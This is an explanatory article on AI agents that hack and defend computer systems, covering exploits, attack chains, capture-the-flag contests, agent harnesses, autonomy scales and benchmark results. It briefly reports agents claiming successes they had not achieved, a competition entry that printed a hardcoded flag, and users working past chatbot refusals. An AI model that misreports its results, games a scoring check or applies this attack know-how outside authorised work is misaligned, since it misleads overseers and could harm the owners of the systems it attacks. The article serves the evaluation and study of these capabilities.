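# Autonomous AI in cyber offence and defence

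## Basic ideas of hacking contests, exploits and attack chains

Autonomous AI in cyber offence and defence means AI systems that break into or protect computer systems by choosing and carrying out a series of steps themselves. Security workers first used language models as advisers, asking a question, reading the answer and then doing the work themselves. Developers have since given models tools and let them act, and researchers call such a model an agent. Agents now solve hacking puzzles, look for flaws in software, write code that takes advantage of those flaws, move through networks and repair programs.

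Most of the terms used to evaluate AI agents in cyber offence and defence are older than the agents. They come from hacking contests, from firms paid to break into their clients' systems, and from investigators who reconstruct real attacks.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

Suppose a company lets its customers view their invoices on its website. A customer logs in, opens an invoice and notices that the page's address ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042, and the site shows her another customer's invoice, because it checked that she was logged in but not that the invoice was hers.

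The missing check is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implied security policy. Even if the company never wrote down that customers may see only their own invoices, letting them see other people's violates an implied policy. Programming mistakes can create vulnerabilities, but so can wrong settings and unforeseen interactions between systems. The term is used loosely, and the entry for *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions from its own publications and those of other government bodies, including one as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity".

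An exploit is a working method that turns a vulnerability into a concrete effect. The customer showed that the flaw is real by changing one digit. A small program that collected every invoice on the site would exploit the same vulnerability with a much larger effect.

Flaws of this kind have caused some very large leaks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and two US agencies warned about them in July 2023, in *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*. One of their cases is a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million personal files in 2019, including bank statements and mortgage documents. The agencies explain that no standard software component fixes the problem, because each application has its own rules about who may see what. OWASP (2025), a foundation that ranks the risks to web applications, ranks the wider category, "broken access control", first. On average,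 3.73% of the applications in its data had at least one weakness of this type. The true share may well be higher, since the data mostly cover what automated tools can test for, and some of those tools cannot detect the invoice flaw.

The invoice flaw takes about as much effort to exploit as to notice, but some other flaws take much more work to exploit once they are found. In memory corruption, an attacker makes a program write data outside the memory reserved for it, or use memory that the program has already released. Often the program only crashes, and an expert can need a long time to turn that crash into control of the machine. A person or an agent may therefore be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them.

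When a company fixes a flaw in its website, the flaw is gone for every customer at once. Software that thousands of organisations install themselves must be updated on each machine, so CERT/CC distinguishes between a vulnerable product and a vulnerable instance of it. Many machines may keep running the old version after the maker publishes a fix. A known (publicly disclosed) vulnerability can stay useful to attackers as long as such machines exist.

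A zero-day, in the plainest sense, is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, but specialists disagree on the definition. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing meanings each for "zero-day vulnerability", "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack". They differ over what has to come first: the maintainer's knowledge, the public's knowledge or the fix. Google's threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counting a flaw only if somebody maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. By that test, they found 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

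The choice of definition affects how one reads news about AI. An agent that finds an unknown flaw and reports it privately has found a zero-day in the plain sense, but Google counts the flaw only if somebody attacks with it before the patch comes out. Agents could therefore find a thousand such flaws without raising Google's yearly figure.

### Exploit chains and attack chains

Makers of phones and browsers assume that some part of their software will fail, so they build in several layers of protection. A browser, for instance, runs the code from a web page in a sandbox, an area with little access to the rest of the device. An attacker who takes over the page's code is still confined to the sandbox. Getting out requires a second vulnerability, and getting full control of the device may require a third. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities in this way to defeat the successive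 protections of one system.

Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit chain that attackers used against Android devices. It combined three flaws, one each in the part of Chrome that displays web pages, a graphics library and the graphics chip's driver. Several chains that came to light in 2025 had three or more links. Longer chains also distort the statistics, because a single attack can now add three zero-days to the total. The analysts give this as one reason their count of mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in a year.

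An attack chain is the full sequence of steps an intruder takes, usually across many machines, to go from knowing nothing about an organisation to achieving their goal. In its simplest form, it runs as follows.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker learns which of the organisation's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there.
2. **First access.** The attacker gets a foothold on one machine or account, perhaps through a vulnerability, perhaps with a stolen password or a deceptive email.
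3. **Privilege escalation.** The foothold usually carries an ordinary user's rights. The attacker turns these into an administrator's.
4. **Lateral movement.** From the first machine the attacker reaches others, often with passwords or connections found along the way.
5. **Goal.** The attacker copies the customer database, encrypts the files for ransom or stops a machine from working.

An exploit chain may get an attacker through a single step of an attack chain, most often first access or privilege escalation. An attack chain may also contain no exploits. For example, an intruder might buy a working password and find the customer database open to every employee. CERT/CC's definition of a security incident allows for cases like this.

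Real attackers often repeat steps in the list, looking around again on each new machine and going back when they hit dead ends. Defenders have developed more detailed models of the process, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds on two of them. Lockheed Martin's model has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. It details how an attacker gets into a machine and maintains communication with it, but has no separate stage for moving on to the next machine. The other model, MITRE ATT&CK, catalogues methods that attackers have actually used and sorts them by purpose, including lateral movement.

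Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use these maps to look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most and defenders have the best chance of stopping them. They measure the difficulty of a stage by the time, labour and knowledge it demands and by how easily an attacker can repeat it against many targets. On this view, an AI system that removes a bottleneck could make a whole type of attack easy, while further easing an already easy stage changes little. They also found that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and paid less attention to stages such as avoiding detection and keeping access.

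### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, contestants solve security puzzles. Solving a puzzle reveals a hidden string of text, the flag, which they paste into a scoring system to get points. The DEF CON hacking conference has run a well-known CTF since 1996. *CTFusion* (2026) counts 192 competitions between January and August 2025 just on CTFtime, a website where organisers register their events.

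Most contests follow the jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describe it as a set of artificial challenges that teams can solve in almost any order without getting in each other's way. The usual categories are these:

- **Web security:** the player attacks a website, for example by getting it to pass a forged instruction to its database.
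- **Cryptography:** the player breaks a flawed encryption scheme or a flawed implementation of a sound one.
- **Reverse engineering:** the player gets a finished program without its source code and has to work out what it does.
- **Binary exploitation**, or "pwn": the player attacks a program running on a remote server, often through a memory error.
- **Forensics:** the player digs the flag out of a damaged file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

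The flag is an exact string, so a computer can mark the answer. Organisers often lower a challenge's point value as more teams solve it, using the number of solvers as a measure of difficulty. The hardest challenges at one San Francisco contest were worth up to ten times as much as the easiest, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026).

Attack/defence is the older format. Each team typically gets a server or small network running the same deliberately flawed services as the other teams. CTFtime's *ctf wtf* explains that teams usually have some time to study and patch their own services before the organisers connect the networks and the teams start attacking one another. A team that finds a flaw can exploit it against every rival that has not yet patched it, but also has to patch its own services before a rival exploits them.

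The rules usually prevent a team from defending a flawed service by simply switching it off, because a team earns points only while its services stay up and working. This also makes patching harder, since a hasty repair that breaks the service loses points too. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider the format closer to real security work than jeopardy, but harder to run and less suitable for beginners. A strong team can seize the servers early and lock everyone else out. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports matches in this format between two AI systems, which attack each other's services for up to 20 minutes. A match ends early if one system captures all of its opponent's most protected flags.

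Another classification, in *CTF for education* (2026), has four types, including attack-based contests, defence-based contests and training games. In some events, contestants attack real commercial software to look for unknown flaws instead of solving ordinary puzzles. Agents have also changed the ordinary contests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) likens the human who plays through an agent to a middleman who checks its output.

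### Security work outside the contests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The client and the testers agree beforehand on the scope, meaning which systems the testers may touch, and the testers deliver a report at the end. A red team also attacks with permission, but it pursues a goal as a real intruder would, often without warning the client's defenders, in order to see whether they notice. (In AI companies "red teaming" usually means trying to make a model misbehave. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, avoids the term as too ambiguous.)

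In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities under published rules and pays for valid reports. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's logs and alarms, decides which of them point to an attack, and responds.

### How the settings differ

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defences, and it falls between a contest and a real network. The table compares it with a CTF, a penetration test and a real intrusion. "Noise" means the traces that an attacker's actions leave in logs and network traffic.

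| | CTF | Cyber range | Penetration test | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known solution** | Yes, and often published afterwards | Usually, but known to the builders only | No; there may be little to find | No, but the attacker can try another victim |
| **Size** | One small program or a few machines | A handful of machines up to a model of a company network | The client's real systems, within the agreed scope | The whole organisation, sometimes its suppliers too |
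| **Active defenders** | None in jeopardy; rival teams in attack/defence | Only if the builders include them | Varies; the client may tell them about the test | Often, though their quality varies |
| **Penalty for noise** | Usually none | None, unless the range records alarms | Small in an announced test, large for a red team | Discovery can end the attack |
| **Consequences** | Lost points or disqualification | The builders reset the network | Possible damage to live services; legal trouble outside the scope | Harm to the victims; possible prosecution |

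A known solution makes a hacking challenge easier. Players can be sure that a way in exists and that it is worth persisting. Contestants also often publish their solutions, so a language model's training data may include the answer or a similar one. Ghanem, who works on cyber evaluations at the UK's AI Security Institute, cites these published solutions as one reason the institute commissioned private challenges.

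Ghanem also criticises the size of CTFs and how they are defended. A typical CTF has a few small Linux machines and few false trails. The network is flat, so each machine can reach all the others and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Good defensive monitoring is rare, although the ability to avoid it is probably the first thing Ghanem would want to test. The institute's ranges add other operating systems, barriers between parts of the network, and monitoring. However, as of February 2025 they started with the attacker already inside, so they did not test the first steps of the attack chain.

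Include Security sells penetration tests, so it has an interest in stressing how they differ from CTFs, but its main argument is easy to check against the invoice example. Finding the flag proves success in a CTF, but a penetration tester who changes a number in an address and sees a new document has not yet proved that there is a flaw, because the company may have meant that document to be public. The tester has to find out what the business intended before reporting a flaw, and may have to do so hundreds of times in a system with millions of lines of code.

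Mistakes also do more harm on live systems. An agent in a contest can try any attack, but a penetration tester who follows a promising connection from the client's server to a machine outside the agreed scope may have broken into another company's systems.

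## From copilot to agent

The first security tools built on large language models were copilots, which suggest or explain while a person carries out each step. Two systems from 2023, one for penetration testers and one for defenders, worked this way.

### The copilots of 2023

Language models produce text and cannot run commands on their own. To measure how well models could do a penetration test, *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu et al., 2023) therefore had experienced testers run the commands for them. The model received a description of a target machine and proposed a command. A tester ran it, copied the output back into the conversation and asked for the next step. The testers were told not to add their own ideas, even when they could see that the model was making a mistake.

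The targets were 13 practice machines, which the researchers divided into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning for open services or cracking a password. GPT-4, the best of the three models, broke into five machines and completed 95 sub-tasks. It handled single steps well but lost track of the test as a whole. The most common cause of failed trials was that a model had lost earlier results (74 cases), followed by false commands (55 cases), some of them for tools that do not exist. The models also tended to focus on whatever had come up most recently and neglect openings they had found earlier.

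The team then built a copilot, PentestGPT, to deal with these weaknesses. It divided the work among three separate conversations with the model. The first, the planner, kept a tree of tasks marked as done, failed or still to do, and picked the next one. The second turned that task into exact commands. The third shortened the output of the security tools before it went back to the planner. With GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone had broken into four easy machines and one medium one. Without the planner, PentestGPT completed about 54% as many sub-tasks as the full version and did worse than GPT-4 alone.

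Critics doubted that the model deserved all the credit. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a developer of PentestGPT worked out, without the model's help, that a firewall was making a tool fail. The controlled trials had stricter rules, so the objection applies more to everyday use of PentestGPT than to its measured scores.

Security Copilot, which Microsoft (2023) announced in March 2023, did a similar job for defenders. An analyst typed in a question, for example about a suspicious event. The system combined GPT-4 with a security model of Microsoft's own, ran queries, summarised what had happened and advised on what to do next. It looked and worked like a chatbot, as Foley (2023), in *Microsoft adds a 'Security Copilot' to its AI assistant line-up*, put it. Microsoft warned that its answers could contain mistakes, and the analyst decided what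 to do about them. (Agents that investigate alarms by themselves came to security operations centres later.)

In February 2024 there was still no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention, according to *Hacking with AI* (2024), a study by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council.

### The agent loop

In the PentestGPT trials, the person mostly carried text back and forth. An agent hands that job to a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The basic loop has six steps:

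1. A person states the goal and the scope, meaning the systems that the agent may touch.
2. The model chooses an action.
3. The harness runs it.
4. The output goes back to the model.
5. The model revises its hypothesis about how to reach the goal.
6. A check decides whether the agent has reached the goal. If not, the loop returns to step 2, until the agent succeeds or runs out of budget.

A toy capture-the-flag puzzle illustrates the loop. The agent gets a folder of files and has to find a hidden string that starts with "flag".

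- **Turn 1.** The agent lists the folder. It contains a photograph of a lighthouse, a locked archive and a note: "The keeper remembers the day the lamp was lit." The model supposes that the password is a date and that the photograph contains it.
- **Turn 2.** The agent looks at the photograph. A plaque over the door reads 1871.
- **Turn 3.** It tries 1871 as the password, and the archive stays locked.
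- **Turn 4.** It tries the same year in words and in Roman numerals. Both fail. The model goes back to the note, which mentions a day, and concludes that a year is not enough.
- **Turn 5.** It reads the hidden information stored in the photograph's file. A comment there says "1 March 1871".
- **Turn 6.** It tries the full date in digits. The archive opens and contains one line: iodj{odpsolw}. This has the shape of a flag, and "iodj" becomes "flag" if every letter moves back three places in the alphabet.
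- **Turn 7.** It moves all the letters back and submits flag{lamplit}. The scoring system accepts the answer and the harness stops.

The agent lost two turns to the wrong guess. A weaker agent might have kept varying the guess from turn 4 until its budget ran out, trying 1871 backwards, then with a space, then with "lighthouse" in front. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) call this fixation in *Big Enough to Break Out*. They do not count a new username or password list as a new approach when they judge whether an agent is stuck.

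PentestGPT itself has become an agent. By January 2026 it could work without a person running its commands (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*). Lovelace and colleagues describe the July 2026 version, which splits the loop between two model roles. A "supervisor" picks one task, and an "executor" carries it out with tools. An ordinary program between them, with no model in it, checks that the task fits the plan, limits retries and controls what goes into the permanent record.

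Automating the loop did not make much difference at first. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) compared an agent based on GPT-4o with a person using the same model through the ChatGPT website. On three practice machines, both completed between 15% and 25% of the sub-tasks, with the agent slightly ahead. The experiments with the agent cost $96.20, compared with $20 for a month of ChatGPT.

Lovelace and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2026. They ran the old PentestGPT, in which a person types the commands, on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and the new autonomous version on Claude Opus 4.8. The new system broke into all three practice machines. The old one broke into one and completed about half of the sub-tasks on the other two. The model did the planning in both systems, so automating the typing probably explains little of the difference. The newer model and the better harness may explain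 most of it, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. The models may also have seen published solutions for all three machines.

### Memory, parallel agents, budgets and checks

**Memory.** A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. At the time of the first PentestGPT study, GPT-4 could handle 8,000 or 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a single scan could produce thousands. Harnesses therefore store findings outside the conversation and give the model a selection. In the 2026 PentestGPT, a database keeps everything, but the supervisor is normally given only a few recent tasks and observations. A password found in the first hour may therefore be missing from the model's input when a login page turns up in the third, even though it is still in the database.

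Lovelace and colleagues tested whether better memory would help by giving both versions of PentestGPT notes on everything the agent had already examined. Neither version did better, and the old one took almost three times as long to think at each step. In the stalled runs they reviewed from the old system, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a concrete plan of attack. The test provides little evidence about long attacks, though, because the new system never lost track of its findings on these short targets in the first place.

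A larger analysis, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives memory more weight. It covers 200 records of failed attempts by five systems. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory. Forgetting earlier findings accounted for 18% of all failures, and committing too early to one line of attack for 16%. In another 12%, the agent balanced exploring and attacking badly, typically by continuing to collect information without ever using it. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

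Several agents can work in parallel, following different leads or specialising in different jobs. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent sorts puzzles by category and passes each to a manager, which calls on specialists for tasks such as debugging. Another agent criticises the specialists' scripts. Separating the jobs makes it harder for one agent's invented finding to mislead the rest, but details can be lost at each handover, and these systems are harder to build. Of 18 beginner teams in the same study, 17 chose a single agent.

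Better models also reduce the advantage of elaborate designs. In 2026, Deng and colleagues compared five systems on 104 web puzzles. The systems solved between 27% and 39% of the puzzles with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the weakest design with GPT-5 did slightly better than the best design with GPT-4o.

Running many copies of the same agent helps less than one might expect. In 2023, the PentestGPT team made five attempts at each of ten machines on a training website. Seventeen of the 50 attempts succeeded, all on the same five machines. Repetition can make up for bad luck, but not for what the model does not know how to do. Copies that work on the same target can also affect each other. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND, a US research organisation, saw one model save time and money by using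 the progress a different model had already made on a machine.

**Token budgets.** A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Long tool outputs and long reasoning both use it up. Harnesses often also limit spending, time or the number of actions. In one set of tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed 300 interactions, 245 minutes and $40 for each attempt or challenge.

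Agents often use these budgets badly. Deng and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to agents' inability to tell whether a route will take three steps or thirty. An agent may therefore use its whole budget on a dead end. It may also leave a workable route before exploiting the flaw, which *MazeRunner* (2026) lists as "premature abandonment". When Deng and colleagues added running estimates of difficulty to their agent, the rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27%.

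An agent can also exhaust its budget of turns while it is still making progress. Lovelace and colleagues exclude such runs from their statistics on reasoning, because running out of turns does not show that the agent was stuck.

Models sometimes report successes they have not achieved, so their results should be checked independently. In a CTF, the scoring system compares the submitted flag with the correct one. Elsewhere, the harness needs another test. The 2026 PentestGPT accepts an observation only if it is an exact excerpt from a command's real output. This keeps invented evidence out of the record, but an agent can still misinterpret the output it quotes.

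Even a correct flag does not prove that the agent solved the puzzle. Xi and colleagues rejected a competition entry whose program carried out several genuine code-breaking steps, then printed a correct flag that someone had written into it beforehand. The judges could not tell where the flag had originally come from.

### A scale of autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe anything from a program that runs overnight to a weapon that chooses its own targets. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who distinguished ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. For security work, it helps to ask separately who chooses the target, who plans, who acts and who approves.

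| Level | Chooses the target | Plans | Acts | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0. Scripted tool** | Person | Programmer, in advance | Tool | Person, by starting the tool |
| **1. Copilot** | Person | Person, with AI suggestions | Person | Person, at every step |
| **2. Agent with step-by-step approval** | Person | AI | AI | Person, before each action |
| **3. Supervised agent** | Person | AI | AI, within set limits | Person sets the limits and can stop the run |
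| **4. Unattended agent** | Person | AI | AI | Nobody during the run; a person may read the results |
| **5. Unsupervised system** | AI, within a broad mandate | AI | AI | Nobody |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats the step from level 2 to level 3 as the critical one. At level 2 a person approves each action, while at level 3 the person approves a set of actions in advance, preferably ones that are easy to reverse, and then watches the system. This saves a lot of time, but the person now has to foresee what could go wrong.

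Level 5 matches the definition of an autonomous cyber weapon in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). A state authorises the deployment and people set its outer limits, but the system selects individual targets from a set and attacks them without real-time human approval.

Some systems fall between copilot and agent. In the 2023 PentestGPT trials, a person carried out every step, as with a copilot, but had no say in the plan.

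A highly autonomous agent is not necessarily a highly capable one. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A simple agent that does calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a brilliant one that has to ask before every command. The same model can therefore operate at level 2 in one company and level 4 in another, depending on the settings.

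### Automation sold as autonomy

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that security companies sell automation as autonomy. By his definition, an automated system carries out predefined tasks, like a factory robot repeating the same weld, while an autonomous system adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. Customers who believe a product is autonomous may stop supervising it and miss its mistakes. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops its own hacking agent, CAI, so he is criticising competitors.

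His main example is XBOW, whose AI penetration tester reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a bug bounty website. The company advertised it as "fully autonomous" and wrote that it "requires no human input". But XBOW's security staff reviewed its reports before submitting them. The system also relied on validators, automatic checks that, for instance, opened a web page in a browser to see whether an attack had worked.

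The human review contradicts the advertising, but it does not show that people did the hacking. The review took place after the system had found the flaws, and XBOW said its purpose was to comply with the website's policy on automated tools. On the scale above, an agent can search unattended and still need a person's approval to file a report. The validators are even weaker evidence that people did the hacking, because their checks are automatic and involve no human.

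The top level of Mayoral-Vilches's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, is also very demanding. A system must handle all security tasks in all conditions without human intervention, and it doesn't qualify if a person can veto any of its decisions. No human professional could handle all tasks in all conditions either. The scale also counts how many jobs a system can do (planning, scanning, exploiting and repairing), so an agent that attacked networks with no supervision but never repaired anything would not get past level 3.

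A narrower version of his complaint is stronger. XBOW's system adapted to what it found, so it was more than automation by his definition, but the company described a supervised process as an unsupervised one. His own company has also moved towards describing its software as unsupervised. In 2025 he called CAI "semi-autonomous" in practice. A year later, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote that CAI lets developers build agents that work from start to finish without human intervention, and that human oversight is optional. Both descriptions may be accurate for different settings of the same software, but a buyer would need to know which setting produced the advertised results.

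### RAND's two studies

RAND has given the same hacking challenges to people with chatbots and to AI agents. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study, a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute and run from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial recruited 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

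The chatbots generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either. Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

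The trial was too small to tell a moderate benefit for novices from luck, so the lack of a significant result does not show that the chatbots were useless. If novices made up half of the sample, for example, each group would contain about 39 of them, and chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 points. The result is clearer on the harder chains, because almost everyone failed.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

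The models in the second study were newer, and they could act for themselves instead of advising a person. RAND's comparison does not show how much each change contributed. No novices ran the agent in the second study. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but a trial with real novices would be stronger evidence.

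The challenges also had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch for attacks and respond to them. Sperisen and colleagues think that CTFs of this kind may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and want future tests to include defenders. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone cannot measure.

### A competition between levels of autonomy

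Xi and colleagues analysed the results of a 2025 student competition at CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event. The competition allowed different ways of working with language models to be compared within a single year. In the main contest, teams from North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India had ten days to solve 16 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges using language models. They could converse with a model, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two. Each team had to submit its conversations or the agent's records so that the judges could see how it had obtained the flags.

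| | Teams | Average solved (of 16) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in conversation with a model** | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| **Agent alone** | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| **Combination** | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

These averages come from only 22 of the 75 registered teams. Many never took part, and the figures leave out teams that solved nothing or could not document a solution. One group had only two teams and another had three, so a single strong team could shift either group's average. The teams also chose how to work, and those that could build an agent probably knew more about security and programming to begin with. Xi and colleagues warn against treating autonomy as the cause of the higher scores.

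A person still seemed to help with some types of puzzle. The two agent-only teams solved none of the reverse engineering challenges. The combined teams solved 44% of them on average, and the teams conversing with a model solved 12%. In binary exploitation, where attackers need many rounds of testing and debugging, the agent-only teams solved 20%, the combined teams 27% and the conversational teams 5%. Three of the five challenges in that category went unsolved.

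Many of the conversational teams did not guide the model much. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 48 of their conversations. Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. In 29 of the 48 conversations, the person left the problem to the model and mostly asked for the next step or a full solution. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, compared with about ten when the person and the model reasoned together. The agent in the lighthouse puzzle had not yet tried its first password after two rounds.

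IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a related pattern at a much larger 2025 event, reported by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests. The company found that AI agents helped experienced teams but were associated with weaker results among less skilled ones.

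## Capture-the-flag results

Machines played capture the flag years before language models could. On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a tournament in Las Vegas in which seven computer systems attacked one another without human help. The winner then entered the DEF CON contest against some of the world's best human teams and came last.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 groups registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tournament, and seven reached the final. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains how the winning system, Mayhem, worked. Brumley headed ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem.

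The tournament was a form of attack/defence. The organisers sent every system the same programs without their source code. Each system looked for flaws, wrote exploits against its rivals' copies and sent back repaired versions of its own. The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

Mayhem found flaws mainly through fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and records which ones crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down a particular path. Suppose a program opens a hidden menu only if the number a user types, multiplied by three and increased by seven, equals 3,703,708. A fuzzer guessing at random could run for a long time without opening the menu. Symbolic execution solves the equation and gets 1,234,567, after which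 the fuzzer can test the menu.

Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%, but these figures count only the method that made the final discovery. Brumley writes that symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program first, before the fuzzer took over.

Mayhem repaired programs by rewriting their compiled code. It added general protections, which make attacks harder even when no one has found a flaw, and put safety checks where it had found flaws. It also generated tests of each program's normal behaviour and ran them on the repaired version to check that nothing had broken. Mayhem lost points for repairs that slowed a program down or used more memory. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem could do better by running the flawed original, unless a rival seemed to be attacking it. The organisers also gave every patch to the other systems, which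 could copy it or look for a way around it.

Mayhem could do all this very quickly, but it looked only for the types of flaw people had programmed it to find. After an audit, DARPA (2016) confirmed it as the winner, ahead of Xandra and Mechanical Phish. ForAllSecure received $2 million, and Mayhem became the first machine invited to the DEF CON contest. Computerworld noted that people did not expect it to do well there.

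Mayhem finished 15th of 15 with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winners, Carnegie Mellon's PPP, had 113,555. On two of the three days, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams.

The puzzles were much harder than those in DARPA's tournament, and the contest also had a technical fault. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast produced by ForAllSecure, people who had worked on Mayhem or played against it recalled that the contest's recordings of network traffic had the sender and receiver reversed. The human players noticed and swapped them, but Mayhem could not interpret the recordings until one of its builders spent a night changing its software. The result is a poor measure of what Mayhem could do alone, because the fault held it back and a person helped it.

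Mayhem surprised its opponents at least once. PPP's players had found a bug that looked too awkward to exploit, and while one of them was still working on it, Mayhem used it to attack them. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches. A human team's patch might contain a backdoor, but PPP's captain had worked on Mayhem and knew that its patches did not.

One team used its own machine from DARPA's tournament alongside its human players. The team came tenth, and Brumley's table lists Shellphish, the builders of Mechanical Phish, in that place. Alex Rebert, a co-founder of ForAllSecure, pointed out that when a mixed team does well, it is hard to tell whether the people or the system deserve the credit.

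### Public collections of puzzles

Language models had different abilities. They could read a puzzle's description, write programs and choose among ordinary security tools, including the kinds built into Mayhem. To measure these abilities, researchers collected puzzles from past contests into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to test a model. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, compiled later results on three of these benchmarks.

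| Benchmark | Puzzles | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| **InterCode-CTF** | Beginner puzzles at high-school level, 85 of them usable | 81 of 85, with five attempts at each (2024) |
| **NYU CTF Bench** | 200 puzzles from the CSAW student contests of 2016 to 2024 | 118 of 200, or 59%, by Claude Opus 4.5 (April 2026) |
| **Cybench** | 40 professional-level puzzles from four contests | 92.9% with one attempt, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) |

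The earliest scores on InterCode-CTF were much lower. Later teams raised them by improving the set-up around the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. By 2024, the researchers who reported the score of 81 of 85 considered the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

Cybench took longer to saturate. When it came out in 2024, agents could fully solve only puzzles that human teams had solved fairly quickly, and the hardest puzzle had taken the first human team 24 hours and 54 minutes. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97% with ten attempts at each puzzle. It wrote about 20,000 tokens for a typical solution and between 240,000 and 360,000 for the hardest ones. Epoch AI judges in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April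 2026, also essentially saturated the benchmark.

These scores are hard to compare with older ones. Some entries on Cybench's leaderboard cover only 35, 37 or 39 of the 40 puzzles, and leaked answers affected some earlier results. Published solutions may also have raised some scores.

Models still could not solve all of NYU CTF Bench in April 2026. Researchers ran ten models in the same harness, and the results varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of the challenges, GPT-5.2-Codex 18% and GPT-5.2 13.5%. Binary exploitation was consistently the hardest category. Results also depended on the tools available. Gemini 3 Pro scored its 52% in an environment full of security software, but solved 42.5% in a more ordinary one.

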